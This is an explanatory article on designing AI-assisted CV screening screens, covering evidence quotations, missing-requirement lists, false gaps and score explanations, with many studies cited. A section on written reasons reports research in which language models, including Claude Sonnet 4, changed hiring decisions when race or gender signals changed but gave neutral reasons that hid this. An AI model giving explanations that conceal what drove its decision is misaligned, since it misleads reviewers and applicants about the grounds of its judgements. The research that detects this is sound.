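The quotations usually supported part of a claim but left out a detail, and were rarely irrelevant. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation, but its quotation didn't mention the 12 weeks. A hiring system might similarly credit the biology graduate with four years' work on admissions data, but quote the line about monthly reports without the dates above it. The judgement would be right, but the reviewer would have to find the dates herself. Splitting the requirement into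 the type of work and its length, and quoting a passage for each, should make this less common. Zhang and colleagues also found that telling models to support every point of a claim helped most of them to some degree.

The exact-match check is more useful with weaker models. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed, compared with all of Claude Opus 5's.

These results come from medical guidelines, which are longer and more formal than CVs. The judging model received only the question, the claim and the quotations, so the study couldn't detect contrary evidence that a model had left out. The judging model's verdicts agreed well with those of two human annotators on 70 cases, although both annotators had co-written the paper.

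Qi and colleagues, who work at the job site Indeed, do have recruitment data, but they measured how accurately a model checks what another model has written. A typical statement to check is that a candidate has five years of Python experience. The checking model, GPT-4.1 mini, was right 80.5% of the time about whether such text matched its source, and 88.1% of the time when it had to list the claims and check each one separately. The hospital's display would have 120 rows for the 40 applicants in the top group. If the 88.1% rate carried over, the checker would misjudge about 14 of those rows.

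Some of those mistakes would be false alarms. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) includes an audit of 50 sentences from AI-written CV summaries that an automatic checker had flagged as poorly supported. Most were paraphrases of what was in the CV. Reviewers who see too many such warnings could learn to ignore them.

An employer can also test whether the cited passage affects the judgement. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) uses pairs of CVs, one with the passage that proves a qualification and one without it. If the hospital deletes the line about PostgreSQL and the system still marks SQL as "Supported", the system was relying on something else or guessing.

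### The United Nations University prototype

The United Nations University (UNU) has built a screening prototype that compares CVs with written questionnaires. UNU's *Exploring AI-Assisted CV Screening* describes five levels of analysis:

| Level | What decides whether a candidate is "qualified" | Approximate weight of the questionnaire | Listed review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Minimum education and experience | 5–10%, as a tie-breaker | 30 seconds |
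| Moderate | Also critical skills | 20% | 2–3 minutes |
| Comprehensive | Same as Moderate, after assessing each of the job's responsibilities | 35% | 5–7 minutes |
| Extended | Also a separate threshold for each group of required skills | 40% | 10–15 minutes |
| Advanced | Also how recent the evidence is | 45% or more | 15–20 minutes |

If the listed time is the reviewer's own, a reviewer could screen 12 to 16 applicants in four hours at the Advanced level. UNU recommends screening everyone at the Basic or Moderate level first and using the deeper levels only for the best group.

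UNU Campus Computing Centre's *AI-Assisted CV Screening* names four patterns in the comparison. With the hospital's vacancy, they would look like this:

- Convergence: the CV mentions reports from the admissions database, and the applicant's answers explain in detail how she produced them.
- Divergence: the CV claims expert SQL, but the answers are vague or contradict it.
- Hidden strength: the answers describe work with patient records that the CV never mentions.
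- CV-only evidence: the CV documents SQL well, but the questionnaire didn't ask about it.

UNU Campus Computing Centre calls convergence, or agreement between an applicant's two documents, the most reliable form of evidence. Agreement is better than an unsupported claim, but the applicant supplies both documents and may have used the same chatbot for each. It therefore shows that the story is consistent, and confirming the story takes an outside check. Divergence is also ambiguous, since an applicant might write a vague answer because she was in a hurry or the question was unclear. The prototype can label a contradiction a "Red Flag (Overstatement)" and lower the score. Showing the two passages side by side would let the reviewer decide whether they conflict.

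The recommended workflow can miss hidden strengths, which are skills that appear only in the questionnaire, because the prototype ignores them at the Basic level. An applicant who described her patient-records work in the questionnaire but not on her CV could fail this first pass and never reach a level that would give her credit for it.

In the prototype, the model lists the skills it judges a candidate to have shown, and code counts them against the number required. This division is useful, and the count is reliable, but the model's list may be wrong. The code also matches names word by word, so "AWS" matches "Amazon Web Services (AWS)" but "Java" doesn't match "JavaScript". If the model listed the biology graduate's skill as "PostgreSQL", it would probably not match "SQL" either. The system records such disagreements between the code and the model so that someone can examine them.

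Reviewers can also correct the requirements, and the hospital would need this feature. By default, the prototype treats a line that names a degree as one of several ways to qualify, and a line that names only years of experience as compulsory. If it split the hospital's first requirement into two lines, three years' experience would become compulsory even for people with a quantitative degree. The prototype also has a setting that extracts required skills from the advert's list of duties as well as its qualifications, which can turn a passing mention of a task into a condition for the job.

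UNU has not used the prototype for real hiring. Its documentation lists which AI providers' models work with the software and reports informal findings, such as that smaller models have trouble with complex output formats. It describes no test of accuracy, no study with reviewers and no check that quoted evidence appears in the CV. UNU Campus Computing Centre lists bias testing and comparison with experienced recruiters as future work. The prototype offers design ideas, but nobody has shown that it improves decisions.

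### When the summary comes first

An evidence passage helps only if the reviewer looks at it. Surati and colleagues interviewed recruiters in late 2025, and several described putting AI summaries of interviews straight into candidates' files or scorecards. One also kept the full transcripts a single click away, but said that people very rarely went back to review them.

Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the criteria and the information before recruiters think anyone has made a decision. One recruiter insisted that her company's AI tool was basically a time-saving filter and said she didn't need to double-check whom it filtered out. Another said she could move the 15% of candidates an AI agent had approved to the next stage "almost blindly", yet she still felt in control because she was responsible and had given the agent its instructions.

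The criteria can also be wrong without anyone noticing. A recruitment director described a team that used an AI-written scoring guide without reviewing it. The seventh item didn't belong, but nobody noticed until the team wondered whether they should have asked candidates about it. On a screen organized by requirement, an item like that would have a row for every applicant, perhaps with a genuine quotation, and would look like any other requirement. The display should therefore show where each requirement came from, such as the line in the advert or the name of the person who added it.

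The interviews also give a reason to be wary of screens that open with a summary of the candidate. If the hospital's reviewer first reads that the biology graduate has "limited healthcare experience", she may treat the audit-office line as a weak exception. If she reads the line first, she can ask whether the summary is fair. It seems sensible to put the requirements and passages at the top and the summary below them or behind a button, with each summary sentence linked to a passage. This is an inference from the interviews, which didn't test any screen designs. The participants described their own habits from memory, and all of them had used generative AI in hiring, so the interviews can't show how common unchecked summaries are. Most of the examples are also about summaries of job interviews, not CVs.

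### Names, photographs and group statistics

An employer can also choose what to leave off the screen. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a frequently repeated finding that showing how individual candidates performed in earlier tasks can significantly reduce discrimination, while showing how their group performed can increase it.

The claim comes from *Race, Gender and Beauty* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which asked 206 online workers to hire people for a difficult maths task over 12 rounds, choosing from two, four or eight candidates with photographs. Participants earned a bonus if a randomly selected hire did well. A third saw each candidate's score on an easier maths test, a third saw how men and women had scored as groups, and the rest saw neither. The photographs came from a research database and didn't show the people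 who had taken the test.

The table converts the researchers' estimates into differences in the odds of being hired. An asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant.

| Information shown | Black compared with white | Asian compared with white | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2%* | +35% | +43% |
| Individual scores | −16%* | −7%* | +95% |
| Scores by gender | −32% | +43% | +52% |

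These numbers don't fit the popular version of the finding very well. Black candidates were at no significant disadvantage without individual scores, so the scores could not have removed one. The scores did remove the preference for Asian candidates and for more attractive people, but the preference for women grew.

The evidence that group statistics can do harm is somewhat stronger. Going by the published figures, the Black–white estimates with no information and with scores by gender differ by about 2.3 standard errors. But the group statistics covered only gender, and the researchers don't know why they would affect choices by race. They suggest that thinking about one kind of group may have brought other stereotypes to mind. With about 70 people in each condition and many comparisons, the difference could also be due to chance.

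The study still gives employers a reason not to show group averages, such as how often previous hires from the same university succeeded, on an applicant's row. Such an average isn't evidence that this applicant meets a requirement. The study's result for individual scores doesn't easily apply to evidence passages, because a test score is a measured result and a line in a CV is the applicant's own claim. A work-sample test would be closer to the scores in the study.

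Names and photographs are easier to leave out, since neither shows that someone knows SQL. In *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023) used a mock hiring task to test ways of getting people to voluntarily avoid biasing information. HR Dive reports that about 800 people with hiring experience chose from a checklist of seven items about the applicants, two of which could trigger bias (race and gender, and name and picture). People made better choices about what to see when they had to opt in to each item than when they received everything and could opt out. A screen could apply this by hiding the name and photograph until the reviewer asks for them. The reported result is about what people chose to see, so it doesn't show that hiding these details changed who advanced.

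He and colleagues propose hiding visual features as well, based on job seekers' posts on Reddit, but they did not test the idea.

Information deleted from a data field can still appear in the CV's text. UNU's prototype can drop date of birth, gender and nationality from the data it extracts, and its documentation says that the scoring step never sends the candidate's name to the model. But the same documentation says that the model now receives the full text of the CV, which normally has the name at the top, and that no part of the system removes names from that text. These claims about names seem to contradict each other.

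Links to the original create a similar problem for the human reviewer. When she clicks on a passage to check its context, she may see the name and photograph that were hidden on the main screen. The software could also cover them in the original until she records a first judgement.

Sometimes the evidence for a job requirement also reveals a personal detail that could bias the reviewer. If a job requires experience with budgets, an applicant's best evidence might be "Treasurer, Black Nurses' Association". Removing the line would protect her from bias but also remove her evidence. The software could instead show "Treasurer, [professional association]", using brackets to mark the change, and let the reviewer open the original wording later.

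## Listing requirements that seem to be missing

The patient-records row on the biology graduate's file could also be empty. The screen may then add that requirement to a missing-requirement list, which shows the job requirements for which the system found no sufficient evidence in an application. The applicant may still have done the work but left it off her CV, or described it in words the software didn't recognise. Either could lead to a false rejection if the reviewer takes "missing" to mean that she lacks the experience.

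### Four states for a requirement

A screen needs at least four states to keep these situations apart. For the hospital's requirement of two years' work with patient records, they would look like this:

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The application shows everything the requirement asks for | "Audit office, 2021–2025. Monthly reports from the admissions database" |
| Partly met | The application shows some of it, and the screen names the rest | The same job without dates, so the length is open |
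| Not found | The system found nothing relevant in the documents it searched | A CV that gives only employers and job titles |
| Contradicted | The application contains evidence against it | A form answer: "I have never worked with patient data" |

A plain list of missing requirements tends to mix up requirements that the application contradicts with those the software searched for and didn't find. A contradiction is evidence against the applicant, although a misread question can produce one. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, and how weak depends on how thoroughly applicants describe themselves and how well the software reads their applications.

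Some screening systems don't check every requirement. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) describes a matching system that leaves out education level and language requirements. Recruiters had told the developers that both mattered, but there was too little labelled data to train on. Such a system's list of missing requirements would never include a degree, so a reviewer could easily assume that every applicant had one. The screen should mark these requirements "not checked".

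### Combining requirements with "and" and "or"

Many requirements have several parts. One way to combine their states is to rank them from worst to best: contradicted, not found, partly met, met. A requirement whose parts are joined by "or" gets the best state among them, so one met alternative is enough. If the parts are joined by "and", it gets the worst, so one part that the system didn't find leaves the whole requirement unresolved.

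The hospital's first requirement is a quantitative degree or three years of equivalent experience. Suppose an applicant lists no degree but has spent four years as a data analyst at an insurance company.

| | Keyword list | Display that applies the "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative degree | Missing | Not found |
| Three years' equivalent experience | No entry | Met: "Data analyst, 2021–2025" |
| Requirement as a whole | Reported as a missing degree | Met |

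The keyword list is accurate about the degree and still misleading, because this applicant doesn't need one.

When a requirement joins skills with "and", the system might treat a partly confirmed requirement as failed. If the hospital had asked for SQL and Python, and the system found only SQL, the screen should show SQL as met and Python as not found. If the applicant had written that she doesn't know Python, that would contradict the whole requirement, regardless of what else was in her file.

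UNU Campus Computing Centre built this kind of logic into its prototype. The software treats "X, Y, and Z" as three requirements, "X or Y" as a choice, and "e.g., X, Y" as a request for any one example. It also handles nested requirements, such as six years' experience with a high-school diploma or four years' with a bachelor's degree. If an applicant has five years' experience but lists no education, her diploma and degree are both "not found", which leaves both routes and the whole requirement unresolved. The reviewer can settle it by asking whether she has a bachelor's degree. She qualifies if she does, and otherwise she is a year short of the experience needed with a diploma.

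The rules can't decide every case. For example, an applicant with two years' experience and half a statistics degree partly meets both of the hospital's alternatives. The display would show "partly met", and a person would have to decide whether the experience and the partial degree are enough together.

### Where false gaps come from

A false gap is a requirement that the applicant meets but the list reports as missing. The usual causes affect different people.

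| Cause | What could happen at the hospital | Who is likely to lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | The software jumbles a two-column CV and loses the line about PostgreSQL | People with designed or scanned CVs |
| Synonym | "Admissions database" doesn't match "patient records" | People moving from another sector |
| Foreign qualification | The software doesn't recognise a German "Diplom" in statistics as a degree | Immigrants and people who studied abroad |
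| Career break | The software discounts SQL because the applicant last used it three years ago | Parents, carers and people who have been ill |
| Optional item treated as essential | "Python is an advantage" becomes "Python required" | People with the core skills and few extras |
| Invented requirement | The advert mentions monthly meetings, and the software asks for "presentation experience" | People who wrote their CV to fit the real requirements |

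Chen and Xiao tested how parsing and wording affect a model's verdicts. They wrote 102 synthetic candidate profiles and presented each in up to five versions with the same qualifications. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that was best at telling stronger candidates from weaker ones, changed its verdict on a pair of candidates in 29.6% of comparisons when only the presentation changed. For Qwen2.5-7B, simulated layout and text-extraction faults changed 47.2% of verdicts, more than any kind of rewriting. These are small models, well behind the best current ones, and the experiment measured changes in scores, not how often a model wrongly lists a requirement as missing. Some of the changes will also have corrected a mistake.

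Two keyword methods in the same experiment changed only 4% to 5% of their verdicts. This is weak evidence in favour of keywords, because every version of a CV kept most of the phrases the methods search for. The experiment couldn't show what happens to somebody who uses a synonym.

The evidence on foreign qualifications is indirect. In *Hidden Workers*, Fuller, Raman and colleagues (2021) surveyed over 2,250 executives and more than 8,000 people in the US, the UK and Germany who were out of work or wanted more hours. They argue that recruiting software hides capable people from employers by rejecting anyone who lacks an exact credential. Their example is a military veteran who has the skills for a job but no civilian certificate. An applicant with a foreign degree would face the same problem wherever the software searches for the name of a domestic degree.

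Their figures on career breaks are more direct. Among employers that used software to rank or filter applicants, 48% filtered out people with employment gaps of more than six months when hiring for middle-skills jobs, which typically need some training beyond school but no degree. Such a filter ignores the reason for the gap. The employers answered in January and February 2020, before language models became common in screening, so the figure is best read as a record of past practice.

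A newer system may have no such rule and still penalise a break. At its most detailed level, UNU Campus Computing Centre's prototype multiplies the skills score by a factor that falls when the evidence is old. That is reasonable for software that has changed a lot, but somebody returning after three years of caring for a parent would also lose points on SQL, which hasn't changed much.

Language models don't appear to be openly biased against people with career breaks. *BiasLab* (2026) had ten models rate the statement that a candidate with an employment gap performs as well on the job as one without, and also the opposite statement. All ten models' ratings favoured candidates with gaps overall, but DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B leaned slightly towards disagreeing with both statements, so their answers depended on the wording. A model's rating of a general statement may also tell us little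 about how it scores a real CV. The researchers know of no published study that has established whether people with gaps perform equally well once hired, so employers have no good basis for using the filter or for ruling it out.

Optional items accumulate because employers reuse old adverts. In Fuller and colleagues' survey, 72% of employers reused an existing posting for middle-skills jobs or changed it only slightly. Yet 47% of business leaders said that half or fewer of their recent middle-skills hires had met every listed requirement. For high-skills jobs, only 21% said that all their hires had met every requirement. A list built from such adverts would show "missing requirements" for many of the people the employer went on to hire.

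Long lists also multiply errors. Suppose that each requirement has a 10% chance of a false gap for a suitable applicant, and that the errors are independent. With the hospital's three requirements, the chance of at least one false gap is

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

so a rule that rejects anyone with a gap would lose about 16 of the 60 suitable applicants. If the advert had grown to ten requirements, the chance would be 65%, and the hospital would lose about 39.

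In the 2020 survey, 88% of employers said their systems filtered out people who could do high-skills jobs but didn't match the exact criteria, and 94% said the same for middle-skills jobs. Those totals include employers who answered "sometimes", so they show that the problem was widely recognised but not how many applicants it affected. Fuller and colleagues recommend "affirmative" filters, which look for people with the core skills, over "negative" ones, which exclude people for something absent. An AI-written list of missing requirements that triggers a rejection is a negative filter, even if the model reads applications accurately.

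There is much less evidence on invented requirements. UNU Campus Computing Centre warns that its setting for extracting skills from a job's duties can significantly change candidates' scores, but gives no figure for how often this happens.

### How a list of deficits could frame the decision

A list of missing requirements leaves out the ones the applicant meets. Even an accurate list might make reviewers too harsh if they read it before the CV, as an unfavourable summary might. This would be an example of attribute framing, in which people judge the same thing less favourably when it is described in negative terms.

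Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, looked for this effect in hiring. He recruited 750 online participants to act as recruiters and decide whether to interview each of 15 business-school graduates, the first five for practice. Participants saw each graduate's grades, work experience and employability test score, along with a prediction from a statistical model that was right 83% of the time. One group saw the prediction as a chance of success, such as 80%. Another saw the equivalent chance of failure, 20%, and a third saw both.

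The wording had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI (p = 0.31 to 0.62 across three versions of the analysis). Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the grades and work experience may have distracted people from the wording. If so, showing reviewers this evidence could protect them from a framing effect.

The experiment also varied the AI's identity, presenting it as "Maya" with a photograph of a woman, as a robot called "ZAX-D2", or simply as "AI". People agreed with Maya about four percentage points less often than with the plain AI. The paper's abstract calls this difference significant, but it was significant only at the 10% level, and only among the fewer than half of participants who passed both attention checks. It's a weak reason to avoid giving screening software a human face, though there is no obvious reason to give it one either.

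The null result on wording shouldn't reassure employers much. "20% probability of failure" is a number about the whole person, whereas "no patient-records experience" is a specific fault that a reviewer can cite as a reason to reject. The outcome measure could also have hidden an effect. If negative wording made participants harsher on everyone, they would have disagreed with the AI more often about the graduates it favoured and agreed with it more often about the others, and these changes would have partly cancelled out.

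*Bias in the Tails*, a newer test, used a language model as the judge. Models wrote CV summaries with three factual sentences and one evaluative sentence on how well the applicant fitted the job. When the researchers changed only the applicant's name, the facts stayed largely stable, but the evaluative wording varied slightly and occasionally a lot. In a hiring simulation, those differences made the judging model's decisions less stable. This is a reason to keep evaluative phrases such as "lacks depth in healthcare" out of a list that another model will read. The test doesn't show whether human reviewers react in the same way. Neither study ran the most useful experiment, which would show reviewers the same applicants with and without a missing-requirement list.

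Until somebody runs that test, the cautious design shows all the requirements together in the advert's order and makes the met ones as prominent as the others. The biology graduate's screen would then show "two met, one not found", which is also a more accurate summary of her application.

### The case for showing the list

Leaving the list out also causes a problem, because reviewers can't see individual errors in a total score. From the entry "patient records: not found", the biology graduate's reviewer knows where to look, and when she opens the CV and sees "admissions database", she can fix the mistake in seconds.

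*AI Hiring with LLMs* (2025) makes this argument for a system in which several AI agents assess a résumé and a summary highlights the candidate's strengths and missing competencies. But the paper also claims that pinpointing missing competencies eliminates the need to review résumés manually. This weakens the best argument for the list, because a reviewer who no longer opens the résumé cannot discover that an entry is wrong.

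The list can also omit real gaps. *Can AI Judge You?* removed three required qualifications from synthetic CVs for 14 jobs and asked four open models to mark qualifications as present, absent or unclear. The models detected between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the removals. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after the removals, yet it still shortlisted the CV every time. A reviewer who saw only the recommendation would have seen no sign of a problem. Adding MiniMax-M3's list of missing requirements might not have helped, because it detected the fewest removals of the four models.

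Models are less reliable at detecting one missing qualification than several. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave nine models pairs of CVs in which one candidate had all of the other's qualifications and more. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 picked the better one at least 98% of the time. When they differed by one, its success rate fell to 83% or 90%, depending on which model had written the CVs. GPT-4o mini's rates were 50% and 59%. Newer models may do better, but applicants near a cutoff often differ by one qualification, so reviewers most need the list to be accurate in these cases.

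### Wording and next steps

An empty search can't support the label "Lacks patient-records experience", and "Missing" is ambiguous. "Not found in the CV or application form" is better because it names the documents searched, which suggests where else to look. The screen could also show the closest passage the system rejected, in this case the line about the admissions database. Given Sánchez Olszewski's null result, showing this passage will probably help more than changing the wording.

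What the reviewer does next should depend on the state and on the cost of finding out.

| Next step | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Search the original application | First, for anything "not found" or "partly met" | It can't recover what the applicant never wrote |
| Ask the applicant | An essential requirement is still open after the search | It delays the decision, and some people won't reply |
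| Check at interview | The rest of the application is strong enough to earn an interview | Interview places are scarce |
| Reject | An essential requirement is contradicted, or remains unproven after a fair chance to answer | The mistake is hard to discover afterwards |

Suppose 60 of the hospital's applicants have one essential requirement marked "not found" and meet the others. Searching their CVs at a minute each would take an hour, a quarter of the reviewer's time. If the search leaves 25 cases unresolved, the reviewer can send those applicants a standard email asking the same question.

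Questions to candidates about missing requirements need careful wording, because almost everyone will answer yes to "Do you have experience with patient records?" Asking for an example of a report they produced from such records gives the reviewer something to assess. UNU Campus Computing Centre advises employers to tell candidates that admitting unfamiliarity is better than exaggerating. This is good advice, but candidates may not believe it if an honest "no" gets them rejected. The Centre's prototype also suggests missing requirements as interview topics, which suits those that are easier to discuss than to document.

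Castleman and colleagues argue that in high-stakes decisions, models should err towards refusing to choose between two candidates, as they did in most of their errors in the researchers' tests. This creates more work for people but wrongly excludes fewer qualified applicants. Marking a single requirement "not found" similarly leaves the question open for a reviewer. But if the reviewer has no time for the extra work, the open cases will sit in a queue until the post is filled, and those applicants will in effect have been rejected.

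Applicants seem to care a great deal about whether a person is involved. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), 1,919 US job seekers chose between hypothetical screening systems. Human involvement influenced their choices more than an explanation, an opt-out, an appeal or an independent bias audit did. These are stated preferences, but they suggest that applicants would rather have someone check an apparent gap before a rejection than have a right to appeal afterwards.

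The hospital may also waive a requirement for an applicant, perhaps because it can teach her about patient records in a month. The screen should then keep "not found" and show the exception next to it. If the reviewer changes the state to "met" to get her through, the next person to open the file will think she has the experience.

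## Explaining why an applicant got a score

An explanation describes why the system gave an applicant a particular score or rank, while a passage from her CV is evidence about the applicant herself. "Patient records lowered her score" correctly explains the biology graduate's 0.64, but it's a poor reason to reject her, because she spent four years working with an admissions database. A reviewer who treats the explanation as evidence about her will repeat the software's mistake.

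### Three explanations of one score

Another of the hospital's applicants has a statistics degree and three years in a clinic's records office, but has only taken a short course in SQL. The system gives her 1 for experience, 0.25 for SQL and 0.9 for patient records:

0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.67

The fortieth applicant scored 0.80, so she misses the top group. The screen could explain this in several ways.

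| Type | What the screen shows | What the reviewer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Important features | "Points lost: SQL 0.30, patient records 0.03, experience 0" | Whether the software read her CV correctly |
| Counterfactual | "With two years of SQL, she would rise into the top 40" | Whether she already has the SQL, and what else would have lifted her |
| Ranking criteria | "SQL 40%, experience 30%, patient records 30%" | How she did on any of them |

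Which feature mattered most depends on the score used for comparison. Experience mattered most compared with a score of zero, because it added 0.30 and SQL added only 0.10. The applicant lost the most points on SQL, so SQL mattered most compared with full marks. Both answers are correct, but only the second explains why this applicant missed the cutoff. A screen that lists important features should therefore show the direction and size of each effect and the baseline it is measured against.

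Software usually estimates how much each input matters to a learned ranking model by removing or changing one input at a time and recording how far the score moves, because the score is not a simple sum that can be broken into parts. These estimates can mislead when inputs overlap. If a CV mentions both "SQL" and "PostgreSQL", deleting either one may barely change the score, so neither looks important.

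The hospital can test a counterfactual by editing a copy of the application and scoring it again. If two years of SQL raised that match to 0.6, the applicant's total would be 0.81. That statement about her score would hold whoever else applied, but a statement about her rank might not. Ten strong applications the next morning could push the fortieth-highest score to 0.83, and a total of 0.81 would no longer put her in the top forty. Some systems have a worse problem, in which unrelated newcomers materially change an existing applicant's rank. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that such a system may be unsuitable for high-stakes comparisons.

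### Written reasons that leave out the cause

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the score. The breakdown of a weighted sum is faithful because it is the calculation itself, although a language model may have produced the 0.25 for SQL without any visible reason.

Some systems have no breakdown to show. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) describes a small language model that scores a candidate without writing any reasoning. In this kind of scoring, the model assigns a probability to each possible rating, and the score is the average of the ratings weighted by those probabilities. With 10% on a rating of 3, 60% on 4 and 30% on 5, the score would be 4.2. If a product shows written reasons beside such a score, they were generated separately and did not affect it.

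Employers may still prefer this system. In a live experiment, it replaced one that had a language model judge each criterion and then combined the results in a hand-tuned weighted sum. Among the candidates whom employers either kept or removed, the share they kept rose by 7.07% in relative terms. The new model was also fine-tuned for the task, so the experiment doesn't show that explainable scores are inherently worse, but a result like this can give a vendor a commercial reason to drop the version that is easier to explain.

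A language model can also write its reasons before it decides. The reasons can then affect the decision, but they can still omit something that changed it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates, varying the signals of race and gender in otherwise identical résumés. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. They then examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. In every case, the model gave neutral-sounding reasons and never acknowledged race or gender.

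In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such omissions. Their software proposes a factor, writes two versions of each application that differ in that factor, and counts how often the decision flips in each direction. It reports a hidden influence if the flips lean significantly one way and the model cites the factor in no more than 30% of those cases. On 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, five of seven models had a hidden preference for women, and five for candidates with signals such as Black-sounding names. The effects were about three to five percentage points. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers for jobs that didn't ask for Spanish.

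These results should be read with some caution, because about a third of the effects detected across the hiring, loan and admissions tasks had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. The direction of the effects may also partly reflect other differences between the rewritten applications, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But the method is useful even if newer models have different preferences, because it tests what changes the decision instead of relying on the model's explanation. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) similarly uses synthetic freelancer profiles to study the weights a model implicitly gives to ordinary criteria. The hospital could use this approach to check whether SQL really counts for 40%.

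Asking a model for reasons can also change which candidates it accepts. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, adding Meta's company description created a racial gap of 6% to 9% when three models answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned first, then returned when the instructions limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 versions of résumés from a Singapore setting and found that prompting for explanations may amplify bias. An employer that turns on written explanations should therefore retest the system, because its decisions may have changed.

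A rationale can mislead even if every statement in it is true. *JobMatchAI* (2026), a paper on a job-matching platform, reports an audit of 95 generated explanations. None made an unsupported claim, but 28 omitted the factor that had contributed most to the match. A similar explanation for the statistics graduate would accurately describe her degree and clinic work but leave out SQL.

The hospital also should not ask the model what would have changed the applicant's score. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayne and colleagues in which language models could not reliably give the smallest edit to an input that would change their output, because they changed either too much or too little. Editing the application and running it again is slower, but it produces an answer that someone can check.

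### What HR managers understood

A faithful explanation doesn't help a reviewer who misreads it. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) tested this with 410 HR managers in Germany. They recreated part of a dashboard shown in advertising by CVViz, a recruiting-software vendor. The original gave its top-ranked candidate an A grade without explaining why, even though that candidate's skill match was much lower than those of the candidates below.

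Everyone first assessed a plain version that listed three candidates with their rank and skill match. The researchers then randomly assigned each manager to a second version with one type of explanation:

- Important features named what had influenced each candidate's place, such as expected salary and work experience, without the strength of the effect.
- Counterfactuals described what would change the ranking. The third candidate, for example, would come first with five more years of experience.
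- Ranking criteria listed what the system looked for in general, such as more than five years' experience and an expected salary below €50,000.

The managers rated each dashboard on five items, including trustworthiness, transparency and usefulness. They also answered yes, no or "you can't tell" to five factual statements, such as "The data foundation is known". Understanding was measured by the number of correct answers, which would average 1.67 out of five with random guessing.

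All three explanations raised the dashboard's average rating, from 3.10 to 3.31 for important features, from 2.81 to 3.10 for counterfactuals, and from 2.85 to 3.11 for ranking criteria. These gains were significant among managers with medium or high AI literacy, but not among those with low AI literacy.

The results for understanding were different. The table shows average correct answers before and after the explanation, and an asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

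| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

The ranking criteria are the most worrying case. Managers on average thought the dashboard had improved, but every literacy group answered fewer questions correctly and ended up scoring not far above chance.

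Kalff and Simbeck suggest that the criteria overwhelmed people. Or the extra information may have led managers to answer yes or no when the right answer was still "you can't tell". The published averages combine all five statements, so they can't show which explanation is correct.

The before-and-after changes are hard to interpret because everyone saw the plain dashboard first. Practice could have raised the second score, or boredom could have lowered it. No group answered the questions twice on the plain dashboard, so it's unclear how much scores would have changed without the explanations.

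The large gain for important features also started from a suspiciously low baseline. The high-literacy managers in that group scored 1.98 on the plain dashboard, while those in the other two groups scored 2.29 and 2.48. Kalff and Simbeck call the result astonishing and mention a possible systematic bias. If the baseline had been about 2.4, the average of the other two groups, the gain would have been about 1.0 instead of 1.4.

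Comparing only the second screens avoids the baseline problem. High-literacy managers scored 3.35 with important features, 2.55 with counterfactuals and 2.04 with ranking criteria. This suggests that important features work better for these managers than the other two explanations, but it doesn't show that important features work better than a second look at the plain dashboard.

The smaller changes are less certain. A strict correction for the table's nine comparisons would leave only two significant: the gain for high-literacy managers shown important features and the fall for medium-literacy managers shown ranking criteria. The finding that counterfactuals confuse people with low AI literacy (p = 0.031) would no longer be statistically significant.

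Managers rated their own AI literacy, for example on whether they could explain how AI applications make decisions. The high-literacy managers did worse on the plain dashboard than the low-literacy managers in every group, which looks more like overconfidence than expertise. Employers therefore shouldn't use self-ratings to decide who gets the more complicated screen.

The experiment also did not measure hiring decisions. A manager might misjudge whether "the data foundation is known" and still choose the right candidate, or answer all five questions correctly and then follow a bad ranking.

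### Explanations and wrong advice

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) measured selection decisions. In each experiment, participants assessed 16 CVs for a quality-management job at a car company. Half of the applicants met the selection criteria, so each decision could be scored as right or wrong. For participants who received advice, it was correct 75% of the time.

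Three of the experiments tested explanations. Two used heatmaps, which shade the words in a CV that most affect the AI's score. The third used a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red otherwise. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Explanation | Participants | No advice | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV | 328 | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
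| Heatmap, no time limit | 143 | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Bars for each criterion | 320 | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |

Explanations did not significantly help people reject wrong advice, and none of the other differences between explained and unexplained advice was significant. In the experiment with bars, participants were right 76.9% of the time when the advice was correct and 63.0% when it was wrong, which is worse than they did with no advice.

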